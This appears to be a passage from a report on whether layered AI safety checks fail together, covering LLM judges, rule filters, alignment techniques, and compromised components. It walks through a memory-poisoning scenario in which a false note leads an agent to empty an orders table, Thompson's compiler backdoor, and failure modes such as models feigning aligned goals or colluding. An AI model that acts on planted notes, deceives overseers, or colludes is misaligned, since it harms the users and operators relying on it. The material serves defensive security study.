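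*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by looking only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong and measuring how often they chose the same wrong answer. On Helm, a public leaderboard where 71 models answered 14,042 four-option questions, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice among the three wrong options. On a HuggingFace leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% for random choice.

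Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use all the questions and subtract the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Their measure, CAPA, is

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that two models would give the same answer if each sampled its answer from the probabilities it assigns to the options. Expected agreement is the same probability for two hypothetical models that are just as accurate but err independently and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. A score of 0 means the models agree no more than expected from their accuracy, and 1 means complete agreement.

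Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors were independent, they would both be right on 64% of questions and give the same wrong answer on another 1.3%, for an expected agreement of 65.3%. If they actually agree on 76%, κ is 0.107 / 0.347, or about 0.31.

Kim and colleagues' figure leaves out how often two models are wrong on the same question, which is the quantity that matters for judges. A judge that can only allow or block has one way to miss a harmful command, so two judges that both miss it always give the same wrong answer. CAPA does count errors on the same cases. However, both measures compare the models with a baseline in which every wrong option is equally likely to be chosen, even though some wrong answers are closer to the truth. CAPA's baseline also treats every question as equally hard, so differences in difficulty can raise the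 score without any other link between the models.

### Copies of one model

The easiest way to add redundancy is to run one model several times and combine its answers. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) tested this with 15 open-weight models of 3 to 72 billion parameters. The models answered 529 estimation problems, such as how much coffee people drink at a conference, and produced 2.5 million answers in all. Fortuna and Bertalanič measured each error in powers of ten, so an estimate ten times too high has an error of 1.

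Across the problems, the errors of two answers from the same model correlated at 0.906, and those of two answers from different models at 0.591. A standard formula converts these correlations into an equivalent number of independent answers. For N answers whose errors have correlation ρ, it is

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Thirty answers from one model are then worth 1.10 independent answers. Thirty answers from thirty different models would be worth 1.65.

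Each model's repeated answers to a problem varied randomly around their average, and averaging removed this variation as theory predicts. But most of the error was in the average itself. A team of 30 copies reduced the error of a single answer by a median of 1.7%. The reduction would have been 74% to 79% if the answers had also been unbiased on each problem. Letting the copies read each other's answers and revise their own made the answers much more similar but left the shared error almost unchanged.

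Asking the same judge three times about a command would therefore protect the retailer mostly against a chance error in a single verdict. If the judge tends to misread that command, the second and third verdicts will usually repeat the mistake. The benefit of repeated answers depends on the task. On a small set of problems about counting objects in containers, they reduced one model's error by 21.7%, because its answers varied more from one attempt to the next.

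### Models from one developer

Sharing a developer seems to make models' errors modestly more alike, though not in every dataset. Kim and colleagues used regression to separate this effect from that of accuracy. On the HuggingFace leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 6.6 percentage points more often if they came from the same company, and a shared base architecture added another 7.6 points. On Helm, the company effect was only 2.2 points. When 20 models rated how well job applicants' résumés fitted job descriptions, the effect was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

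Some pairs agree far more often than these averages. Meta's Llama 3.2 vision model, which appears to be built on the Llama 3.1 text model, chose the same option as that model on 97% of the Helm questions that both got wrong. But in Fortuna and Bertalanič's estimation problems, pairs of models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than other pairs.

### Models from different developers

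Models from different companies may still make the same errors. On Helm, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that links the two models. For catching errors, a customer who bought both would have had little more than one model.

More accurate models also tended to make more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. In Kim and colleagues' regression on Helm, when both models in a pair are wrong, two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree 13.5 percentage points more often than two average models do. That is about six times the effect of sharing a company. On HuggingFace the increase is 5 points, slightly less than the company effect.

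Goel and colleagues found the same trend with CAPA. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with others in its group that came from different developers. On both question sets, more capable models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions raised similarity only slightly, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Goel and colleagues don't establish the cause, but the trend makes it less likely that two highly capable judges will make up for each other's errors.

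Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, reports even higher correlations for forecasts. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimated the probability of a "yes" on 568 questions with now-known outcomes from the forecasting site Metaculus. Their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, with a mean of 0.77. Spiro cites earlier research that found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, and concludes that the three models amount to "a single oracle with noise".

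That conclusion is too strong because Spiro defines error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Every model's error on a question therefore contains the same outcome, which by itself makes the errors correlate. If half of the events happen, the outcomes have a variance of 1/4. A forecaster who picks a random probability between 0 and 1 adds a variance of 1/12. The errors of two such forecasters would correlate at (1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12), or 0.75, even though their forecasts are unrelated. A better sign of shared error in Spiro's data is that all three models overestimated the chance of a "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

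Errors in the estimation problems also depended on the true answer, since all 15 models tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones. After Fortuna and Bertalanič removed this tendency, the average errors of different models still correlated at 0.60 to 0.69.

Mixing models still helped somewhat there. A team of five different models of similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than teams of copies of each. But none of the 4,928 mixtures that Fortuna and Bertalanič tried did significantly better than a team of copies of the most accurate model. A mixture's error depended almost entirely on its members' accuracy, and hardly at all on how much their errors overlapped.

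*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) reports similar evidence from newer models. It tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905, while a majority vote of all 15 scored 0.843. If the models had the same accuracies but made independent errors, the vote would have scored about 0.98. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but when models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

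Manrique and colleagues conclude that no unsupervised rule for combining the answers could recover the lost accuracy. Their evidence is a single vote in which the weakest model, with a score of 0.577, counted as much as Gemini. Even that vote beat 11 of the 15 models, so it would have been a reasonable choice for a user who didn't know which model was best. A few of the shared errors came from flaws in the test, since some of the hardest questions referred to a document the models never received.

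They also report that models group by capability more than by company. Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, was closer to Gemini than to Claude Sonnet 4.5. But they measured closeness on correct answers as well as wrong ones, so the strongest models would have grouped together to some extent just by being right. CAPA removes this effect.

### How recent the tested models are

The studies cover different generations of models, and the largest ones cover the oldest.

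| Study | Models tested | Relationships compared |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 349, 71 and 20 models on three tasks, from about 2024 and earlier | Same developer; different developers |
| Goel and colleagues | 130 models from a 2024–25 leaderboard | Different developers |
| Spiro | GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro | Different developers |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | 15 models with published weights, with extended reasoning switched off | Copies; same family; different models |
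| Ron and colleagues | 23 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Same agent product; different products |
| Manrique and colleagues | 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM 5.2 | Mostly different developers |

Models from 2026 clearly still err together when they write code and when they answer legal questions. The evidence that errors become more alike as models improve comes from older models, because neither of the two studies of newer models corrected for accuracy when measuring this. The figures for copies come from fairly small models, and a large model that reasons at length before it answers might vary more, or less, from one attempt to the next.

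### Judges that favour similar models

Shared errors matter most directly when one model grades another's work. Kim and colleagues simulated this by using one model's answers as the answer key for grading the others. The judge therefore marked wrong answers as correct when they matched its own mistakes, and marked correct answers as wrong when its own answer was mistaken. As a result, each judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself and underestimated that of stronger ones. The overestimates tended to be especially large for weaker models from the judge's own company.

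Goel and colleagues had nine models judge, without an answer key, whether other models' written answers were correct. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, and 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. But on multiple-choice versions of the same questions, the Llama model answered 51% correctly and the smaller Qwen model only 41%.

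The bias extended beyond a judge's own family. All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. After Goel and colleagues controlled for the models' accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks still ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. They can't prove that similarity causes the higher marks, because nobody has a way to make a model less similar to a judge without also changing its abilities.

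These results suggest that leaving a judge out of the ranking it produces, as people who compare language models often do to avoid bias, removes only part of the bias. Choosing a judge from another company may not be enough either, because models from different companies have so much in common. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each pair of judge and model against answers that people have verified, because a judge's error rate can vary greatly depending on which model's work it is judging.

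## Whether the safety measures around an AI system fail together

Exam questions and programming tasks only approximate what a safety layer does. Yang tested this work directly by giving a rule layer and four judges a set of proposed agent actions and comparing which harmful ones each let through. The rule layer and a judge mostly missed different harmful actions, but two judges often missed the same ones.

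### The actions and the layers

Yang used 1,119 actions, such as shell commands and database queries, each labeled with the correct verdict. The labels were "block" for 560 actions, "allow" for 379 and "warn" for 180. The rule layer came from AgentTrust, a program Yang had built to check agents' actions before they run. The four judges were Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

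The judges read each action but not the short description a person wrote for it, because many descriptions named the threat. When Yang showed the descriptions to a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, the model's misses on one collection fell from five to zero.

The actions came from three collections, and the rule layer had an advantage on two of them. Yang had tuned the rules on the first, which has 300 actions. The second has 630, and when an action exposed a missing rule, the AgentTrust team added the rule and kept the action in the collection. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026), the paper that introduced the program, therefore doesn't claim that its results on this collection are for unseen cases. The standard rules were not written for the 189 actions in the third collection, which involve cloud accounts, network traffic and software packages.

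### A second judge compared with a rule layer

The rule layer missed 13.4% of the harmful actions and Opus missed 10.5%, but only 1.3% got past both, which is about the rate expected if their misses were independent. Of the 75 harmful actions that got past the rule layer, Opus missed seven, or 9%, close to its miss rate on all harmful actions.

Haiku and Opus each missed 59 of the harmful actions. If they failed independently, about six of the harmful actions (1.1%) would have gotten past both, but 29 (5.2%) did. As a second check behind Haiku, Opus let through 49% of the harmful actions that reached it.

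The other pairs followed the same pattern. Misses correlated at −0.04 to 0.04 when one of the pair was the rule layer, and at 0.15 to 0.60 when both were judges. Using judges from different companies didn't remove the correlation. Yang tested the DeepSeek model on two of the collections, and its misses correlated at 0.27 to 0.44 with those of the four other judges, but at only 0.06 with the rule layer's.

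Large panels of judges lose much of their value in the same way. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) estimates that nine judges are worth about 2.2 independent ones, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten are worth about 3.5. Both use the kind of formula by which 30 copies of one model were worth 1.10 independent answers.

Yang explains in a follow-up paper, also called *AgentTrust* (June 2026), why a judge catches actions that rules miss. A fixed pattern can catch commands containing text that is dangerous almost anywhere, such as an instruction to delete every file on a machine. Other dangerous commands look the same as harmless ones. For example, an engineer who reads a stored password to fix a fault may type exactly what a thief would.

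Yang wrote extra rules for cloud systems to see whether more effort would close the gap. Accuracy on the third collection rose from 48% to 56%, but it stayed at 29% for database actions and 50% for software packages. Strong judges scored between 78% and 100% on the categories where intent matters. Yang concludes that rules can't separate such cases even in principle, which is too strong for some of the examples. A rule could compare an upload's destination with an approved list, though it would still miss a theft through an approved destination.

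This explanation doesn't account for what the rules add to a judge, since a judge should recognise an obviously dangerous command too. Judges may all tend to miss disguised commands. Yang marked the actions that used encoded or indirect commands and found that these were less likely than others to get past two judges at once. However, at most three joint misses involved such commands, so the test could detect only a large effect.

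### Counting equivalent independent layers

A joint miss rate depends both on how good the layers are and on how much their failures overlap. To measure the overlap, Yang asks how many independent layers of the same average quality would produce the same joint miss rate. If *n* independent layers each miss a share *g* of harmful actions, together they miss *g*ⁿ. Solving for *n* gives

equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

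Here *g* is the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates, which for two layers is the square root of their product.

For the rule layer and Opus, *g* is √(0.134 × 0.105), or about 0.119, and the joint miss rate is 7/560, or 0.0125. Dividing the logarithm of the joint miss rate by the logarithm of *g* gives −4.38 / −2.13, or about 2.06 layers. For Haiku and Opus, *g* is 0.105 and the joint miss rate is 0.0518, which gives −2.96 / −2.25, or about 1.32 layers, so the second judge added about a third of an independent layer.

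A value above 2 means the pair had slightly fewer joint misses than independence predicts. This could easily be chance, since there were only seven joint misses and Yang's 95% interval for the rule layer and Opus runs from 1.72 to 2.48.

When two layers have very different miss rates, the measure can be high even if the weaker layer is useless. Suppose one layer misses 5% of harmful actions, another misses 50%, and the weaker one misses everything the stronger one misses. The joint miss rate is then 5%, the same as without the weaker layer, but the formula gives 1.62 equivalent layers. Yang therefore reports the lowest possible value next to each result. It is 1.00 for Haiku and Opus, and 1.06 for the rule layer and Opus.

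A pair of layers can also have a high value and still be unsafe. Two layers that each block half of all actions at random count as two full layers, but together they miss a quarter of the harmful ones.

### What each layer adds to the others

Buyers usually see how accurate a safety layer is when tested alone. Yang found that this accuracy was a poor guide to how much the layer would add to other layers.

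Suppose the retailer already uses the three Claude judges and wants to add either GPT-5.5 or the rule layer as a fourth layer. If a "review" verdict doesn't count as stopping an action, the three judges together fail to stop 32 of the 560 harmful actions. The rule layer would stop 28 of those 32 and GPT-5.5 would stop only 13, even though GPT-5.5 misses fewer harmful actions when each is tested alone (9.8%, against 13.9% for the rule layer).

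The extra cloud rules are another example. They lowered the rule layer's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%. But when Yang combined the larger rule set with each possible group of three judges, it stopped no harmful action that the original rules and the same judges had not already stopped. On the third collection, all four judges had already caught every action that only the new rules blocked. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 85.7% of harmful actions when used alone, yet it stopped two or three that each group of three judges had missed.

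A buyer should therefore test a new layer on the harmful actions that get past the existing ones. This takes a large test set when the existing layers work well. In Yang's test, only seven of 560 harmful actions got past both the rule layer and Opus, too few to choose reliably between two candidates for a third layer.

### How to score a request for human review

The GPT-5.5 judge answered "review" on 47 of the harmful actions, far more than any other layer. Its miss rate is 1.4% if these verdicts count as catches and 9.8% if they count as misses. How they are counted also affects the comparison between groups of layers.

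| Layers | Joint misses, "review" as a catch | Equivalent layers | Joint misses, "review" as a miss | Equivalent layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Opus | 29 | 1.32 | 35 | 1.32 |
| GPT-5.5 and Opus | 6 | 1.40 | 27 | 1.34 |
| Three Claude judges | 26 | 1.47 | 32 | 1.46 |
| All four judges | 5 | 1.79 | 19 | 1.65 |
| Rule layer and Opus | 7 | 2.06 | 7 | 2.09 |
| Rule layer and all four judges | 2 | 2.25 | 2 | 2.77 |

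Four judges do slightly better than the rule layer with Opus if "review" counts as a catch, but they let through almost three times as many harmful actions if it counts as a miss. Yang lists five conclusions that changed with the scoring, and counting "review" as a catch favoured GPT-5.5 each time.

The right choice depends on what happens to an action after the verdict. Yang's AgentTrust holds an action marked "review" until a person or another policy decides. At the retailer, where nobody is waiting to decide, the harmful action would never run, but harmless actions marked "review" would get stuck too. If the retailer let such actions through to avoid delays, all 47 would become misses. AgentTrust also returns "review" when it can't reach its judge, so the same change would remove the judge's protection during an outage.

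### How far the results can be generalised

Yang found no correlation between the rule layer's misses and the judges', but this doesn't prove that they fail independently. Yang compared the odds that a judge misses an action when the rule layer has missed it with the odds when the rule layer has caught it, which would be equal if the two failed independently. Yang decided in advance to accept independence only if the data showed that the odds differed by less than a factor of two, and none of the four pairs passed. For the rule layer and GPT-5.5, the data were compatible with a ratio from 0.31 to 10.

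The difference between the two kinds of pair is clearest in the pooled data from all three collections. Within each collection, pairs with a rule layer still had higher values than pairs of judges, but most of the margins of error overlapped.

Tuning may also have helped the rule layer. Yang had used the first collection to write the rules, and on its 129 harmful actions the rule layer and the judge never both missed the same action, whichever judge was used. Later additions to the rules seem to have mattered less, because the verdict on only one harmful action changed when Yang repeated the analysis of the second collection with the older rules.

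The rule layer missed 52.9% of the harmful actions in the third collection. Even if its failures were fully independent of a judge's, it would let through about half of the harmful actions the judge missed. A rule layer that works differently from the judge is of limited value if its rules don't cover the kind of action the agent takes.

The advantage of mixing methods was also smaller on RedCode-Exec, a collection of risky shell scripts from another team. Of the 558 scripts Yang analysed, the rule layer missed 431 and the judges each missed between 336 and 407. Yang scored each pair on a scale where 0 means that their misses overlap completely and 1 means that their misses are independent. Pairs of a rule layer and a judge scored 0.43 to 0.49, compared with 0.86 to 1.10 on Yang's own collections. Pairs of judges scored 0.11 to 0.19.

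None of these tests included an adaptive attacker, who could write a command that matches none of the rules and then look for a version that also gets past the judge.

Yang also estimated how much of the overlap between judges arose because some actions are harder to judge than others. Yang scored each action by how many layers outside the pair missed it, then measured how much overlap remained among actions with the same score. When the score used only the other two judges, difficulty explained 54% of the excess joint misses, or 62% if "review" counted as a miss. Adding the rule layer to the score lowered these figures to 32% and 48%, because that layer's misses reveal little about which actions are hard for a judge. The data do not show which way of scoring difficulty is right.

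An August 2026 study of seven layered safeguards, *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, also could not establish whether they failed together because they shared mechanisms or because the cases were difficult. If two judges share a defect, replacing one may help, but if the actions are hard for any language model, the retailer needs a different kind of check.

### A judge that changed without notice

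In Yang's records, a trusted component also changed while in use. Yang sent the actions to Claude Opus 5 in 112 batches, but an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered 50 of them. Twelve of these followed a refusal recorded in the session log, and the log showed a change of version for two more. For the other 36, the only sign of the switch was a field in each response that named the model.

The change affected some collections much more than others. Opus 4.8 judged 79% of the harmful actions in the third collection, 50% in the second and 32% in the first. Yang had planned to use only the batches from whichever version answered most often, but this would have left complete results for just 279 of the harmful actions. Yang therefore included both versions in the main analysis and disclosed the change of plan.

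Yang doesn't say what caused the switch, but it may have been a feature Anthropic describes in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*. If a classifier flags a request to Opus 5 as possible offensive cybersecurity work, the application by default runs it again on Opus 4.8 and shows the user a notice. *Refusals and fallback* adds that if developers turn on a similar feature, later requests in the same conversation may go straight to the older model without a new refusal, though the response still names the model that answered.

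If this feature caused the switch, the actions that looked most dangerous were the most likely to go to a different judge. A retailer could test one judge thoroughly, and a different judge could then decide the cases the retailer cared about most.

In Yang's data, the switch between Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as the judge made little difference to how the layers' failures overlapped. The rule layer and the judge were worth 1.83 equivalent layers on the actions Opus 5 judged and 2.26 on those Opus 4.8 judged. But changing versions can greatly affect a judge's own miss rate. Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 of the 560 harmful actions, while the older Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 in a later run. Sonnet 4.6 also raised false alarms on 76 of the 379 harmless actions, compared with four for Sonnet 5.

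That difference came from the way the tests were run as well as from the version. An earlier run that Yang recorded as Sonnet 4.6 missed 38 harmful actions and raised only six false alarms. Yang recommends recording which model answers each request. With such a log, the retailer could at least tell which verdicts came from a judge it had never tested.

### Whether alignment techniques share failure modes

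A model's own training is another layer of protection, and developers often combine several alignment techniques (methods for making an AI system act as they intend). Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, asked whether seven of these techniques might fail under the same conditions. They considered training and design methods, but not monitoring or safety tests.

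Dung and Mai ran no experiments. They drew up seven general failure modes from the literature and argued, for each technique, whether each one created a non-negligible chance of failure. The seven are:

- Safety costs more than developers are willing or able to pay.
- AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
- A model learns early in training to pretend that it shares its developers' goals.
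- AI systems collude.
- Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave in many other areas. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.
- Checking a task is not much easier than doing it.
- A model generalises from its safety training in dangerous ways.

The table below gives the results as they appear in Dung and Mai's own table.

| Technique | How it works | Failure modes |
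|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | People rate a model's outputs, and training favours the kind they prefer | Capability jumps, pretence, emergent misalignment, hard checking, dangerous generalisation |
| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | Another model rates the outputs using written principles | The same five, plus collusion |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a more capable model | The same six as AI feedback |
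| Debate | Two models argue opposite sides before a human judge | Capability jumps, collusion, emergent misalignment, hard checking, dangerous generalisation; cost unclear |
| Representation engineering | Developers find and change internal patterns linked to traits such as honesty | Pretence, dangerous generalisation |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits a hard task among weaker models, and a new model learns from the combined result | Cost, dangerous generalisation |
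| Scientist AI | A system explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals of its own | Cost; capability jumps and collusion unclear |

Dangerous generalisation affects six of the seven techniques, all except Scientist AI. Capability jumps, pretence, emergent misalignment and hard checking each affect four. The three techniques at the top of the table have almost the same weaknesses. They also require few resources and are easy to combine with current training methods, so the most convenient combination for a developer may add little protection.

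Iterated amplification and Scientist AI differ most from those three, but both are expensive. Dung and Mai know of no leading system trained with iterated amplification, and they expect a Scientist AI to be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future. They still consider both promising in theory because they have few failure modes, and suggest that publicly funded projects may be better placed than private companies to pursue them. They also think combining debate with representation engineering could be a large opportunity, if the two are compatible. In their table, at least one of debate and representation engineering avoids each failure mode except dangerous generalisation.

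Dung and Mai's text and table disagree in places, which shows how uncertain some of the judgements are. The table lists iterated amplification as not prone to pretence or collusion, but the text says it may be prone to both. The text also counts capability jumps as a failure mode of Scientist AI, while the table marks them as unclear. Later, Dung and Mai say that representation engineering is prone only to pretence, although their analysis also found a risk of dangerous generalisation.

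Even a fully consistent table would be weaker evidence than measurement because it doesn't show how often techniques fail together. Suppose a failure mode has a 10% chance of arising, and when it does, each of two techniques fails 20% of the time. The table would be the same whether the techniques then fail independently, in which case both fail 0.4% of the time overall, or always fail on the same occasions, in which case both fail 2% of the time.

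Training techniques are also harder to combine than safety layers. A harmful command has to get past every safety layer, so any one layer can stop it. Training techniques all change the same model, and one may undo the effects of another. Dung and Mai warn that combining representation engineering with training might teach a model to deceive more effectively. Two techniques that cover each other's weaknesses in a table may therefore not do so in practice.

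Plausible assumptions about shared failures can be wrong. Yang's measurements did not support the expectation that judges from different companies would fail independently, or that disguised commands would cause many of their joint misses.

Yang could measure only failures that current systems make. No test set contains the errors of a highly capable model that has learned to hide its goals, so researchers have to begin with theory when they study such a failure. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory and recommend more research on whether debate can be added to the usual training of large models.

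## What happens when a trusted component is compromised

The failures described so far were mistakes by components that nobody had tampered with. A component can also fail because someone has changed it, or what it reads, to serve an attacker. Miss rates measured before the change are then no longer reliable.

### How a false note could empty the orders table

Suppose an attacker gets a false note into the retailer's memory store, perhaps through a web page that the coding agent read and summarised. According to the note, the retailer's orders have moved to a new table and clean-up jobs may empty the old one. The attacker hasn't touched the agent, the rule layer or the judge.

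Weeks later, an employee asks for a routine database clean-up. The software that runs the agent adds the note to the agent's input, and neither the software nor the agent checks where the note came from.

The memory store has no access to the database, but the agent does. The agent writes a command that deletes every row in the orders table. The rule against dropping tables doesn't match, because the command empties the table instead of dropping it. The judge may still catch the command. But if the judge also checks the memory store to see whether the table is in use, the false note will count in favour of the deletion. The attacker never had a database password and has used the agent's access instead.

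Afterwards, the log contains an ordinary clean-up job and an approved command. If an engineer asks the agent why it emptied the table, the agent can cite the note, and the memory store will return the same note. The engineer needs evidence from somewhere else, such as a database backup or a customer's complaint about a missing order. A botched migration could leave the same note by accident, and the same steps would follow.

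How much an attacker gains depends on the component's privilege, which is what the system permits it to read, change or authorise.

| Compromised component | What the attacker gains | What the retailer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Memory store | The agent's access to the database, if the command gets past both safety layers | A routine task, with a note that justifies it |
| Judge | Approval of harmful commands, but only those that the agent proposes | A normal verdict |
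| Database tool | Direct access to the database | A log entry for the approved command, whatever the tool actually ran |
| Update channel | Control of every component that takes updates, including both safety layers | A successful update |

A compromised database tool is more dangerous than it looks because it runs after both safety layers have finished, so neither can check whether it runs the approved command or a different one. A compromised update channel is worse because an attacker could use it to replace the rules, the judge and the tool together, and so defeat both layers even though their ordinary mistakes are independent.

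### Thompson's corrupted compiler

An engineer who suspects that a component is compromised might read its source code. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) showed why this may not be enough. Thompson gave the example of a compiler, the program that translates human-readable source code into an executable that a computer can run. The C compiler was itself written in C, so an existing compiler had to translate the source code of each new one.

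A harmless case shows how an executable can contain something that its source code lacks. In C, \v stands for the vertical tab, which is character number 11. The compiler's source code can define \v as \v if the existing compiler already has the number. Someone has to write 11 in the source code once, compile it, and then replace the 11 with \v. After that, each new compiler gets the number from the previous one, although the number no longer appears in the source code.

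Thompson used the same method to hide a back door:

1. Thompson added code to the compiler that took effect whenever it compiled the Unix login program. The resulting login program accepted an extra password that Thompson knew.
2. A second addition took effect whenever the compiler compiled its own source code. It inserted both additions into the new compiler.
3. Thompson compiled this altered source code once and installed the result as the official compiler.
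4. Finally, Thompson removed both additions from the source code.

Anyone who then read the source code of the compiler or the login program would find nothing wrong. Recompiling the clean source would not help, because the installed compiler would put both additions back. Thompson concluded that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" could protect people from untrusted code, and said that an assembler, a loader or even the microcode inside a processor could hide the same attack.

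Wheeler (2010) recounts in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* that Thompson tried the attack on another group at Bell Labs, which never detected it. Thompson had also altered the disassembler, which displays an executable's instructions in readable form, so an engineer using it to inspect the compiler would not have found the back door.

The attack is somewhat fragile because the second addition has to recognise the compiler's source code. If programmers change that code enough, the match fails and the next compiler is clean. Wheeler thinks this fragility protects defenders less than it might seem to, because an attacker can include many narrow patterns, and programmers may mistake a malfunction for an ordinary bug and work around it.

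The retailer's engineers vetted the text of each rule in the rule layer, but not the compiler or the other software that turns the rules into a working filter.

### Compiling the source code twice

Thompson's attack assumes that the defender has only one line of compilers. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, developed a test that uses a second one, based on an idea that Henry Spencer had posted in 1998. Call the suspect executable A, its supposed source code s, and the second compiler T. In the simplest case, the makers of A claim to have produced it by compiling s with a compiler built from the same source code. The test then has three steps:

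1. Compile s with T, and call the result B. Its instructions will differ from A's because a different compiler produced them, but if s really is the source code of A, the two programs should do the same job.
2. Compile s with B, and call the result C.
3. Compare C with A, bit by bit.

If A matches its source code, A and C should be identical, because compilers that behave identically produced both from the same source code. Thompson's compiler would fail the test, because A would contain the two hidden additions and C would not. A cannot interfere because it never runs during the test. Wheeler formally proved the method and demonstrated it on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small, deliberately corrupted compiler.

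The proof assumes that T, the computers that run the test and the program that compares the files contain no hidden code that affects the result, and that the way the tester obtained them did not introduce any. Wheeler calls them "trusted", meaning that there is justified confidence in them, which is closer to what this report calls trustworthy. T may be slow, buggy or even malicious towards other programs, as long as it compiles s correctly. The suspect compiler must also produce the same output whenever it gets the same input.

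The method therefore reduces the need for trust without removing it. An attacker has to corrupt two compilers instead of one, and may not know which second compiler the defender will use. It could be older than the suspect compiler, or private. Simply replacing A with T would achieve less, because an attacker who later corrupted T would be in the same position as Thompson.

The programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment made the same mistakes, so one might object that two compilers could too. Wheeler replies that the experiment measured accidental errors on a million inputs. The compiler test has only one relevant input, the source code, and is meant to detect a deliberate change that nobody would make twice by accident. Wheeler concedes that the test would miss an error if both compilers mistranslated the source code in the same way. His reply is convincing for accidents, but if an attacker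 can reach both compilers, whether the test works depends on how well the defender chose T.

Passing the test shows only that an executable matches its source code. An executable built from malicious source code will still pass, and so will one built from official release files that contain a back door, like those of the XZ Utils compression library in 2024. An attacker could also add malicious code to one version's source and remove it from the next. The later version could still inherit the attack despite its clean source code, so Wheeler recommends repeating the test for every release.

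The retailer could have someone test the compilers behind its rule layer and its tools. Wheeler suggests that widely trusted organisations could run such tests and publish a fingerprint of each executable that passes, so that others could check their own copies against it. A language-model judge is harder to check this way, because its training data doesn't specify its verdicts the way source code specifies a program, and repeating the training rarely produces exactly the same model. The retailer can use a fingerprint to confirm that it received the model its supplier released, but not that the model is safe.

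### Why more trusted components can mean more risk

A harmful command has to get past every safety layer. Compromise works the other way when each component has enough privilege to do the harm by itself, because an attacker then needs only one of them. If there are n such components and each has an independent probability c of compromise in a year, the probability that at least one is compromised is

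1 − (1 − c)ⁿ

For ten components with a 1% chance each, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%.

This figure would be lower if the components shared a cause of compromise. If all ten came from one supplier and an attacker could compromise them only together, the probability of any compromise would be 1%, although the attacker would then control all ten. That probability can never exceed 10%, the sum of the separate probabilities. Buying from ten suppliers may reduce shared mistakes but give attackers more suppliers to target.

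The table below combines the two effects. It assumes that one harmful command reaches the retailer's safety layers in a year, that each layer has a 10% chance of missing it and a 1% chance of being compromised, and that all these events are independent. The middle column assumes that a compromised layer can destroy the database itself, while the last column assumes that it can only approve whatever it receives.

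| Number of layers | Chance of harm if a compromised layer can act alone | Chance of harm if it can only approve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.9% | 10.9% |
| 2 | 2.97% | 1.19% |
| 3 | 3.07% | 0.13% |
| 4 | 3.95% | 0.01% |

The third layer does more harm than good if the layers can act alone. It cuts the joint miss rate from 1% to 0.1%, but the chance that it is itself compromised adds nearly one percentage point of risk. If the layers can only approve or block, every added layer still helps. The numbers are invented, and a retailer will rarely know the probability of compromise, but the comparison shows why a new layer's permissions matter as much as its accuracy, and why security engineers recommend giving each component the least privilege it needs.

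### Whether extra guards make a nuclear site safer

The same problem arises with human guards. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many experts wanted more guards at nuclear facilities in the United States. *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (Sagan, 2004) warned that more guards could make the facilities less secure. One reason is that each new guard is a potential insider, a person who can use authorised access to help an attacker.

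Sagan explains the logic with aircraft engines, in a passage that Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes. A second engine can keep a plane flying if the first one stops, but it can also catch fire and destroy the plane. Sagan assumes that 40% of engine failures are catastrophic in this way. If each engine has a 1% chance of failing, a one-engine plane has a 1% chance of being lost. The chance falls to about 0.8% with two engines but rises to about 1.2% with three. According to Sagan, Boeing used a similar analysis when it chose two engines for the 777.

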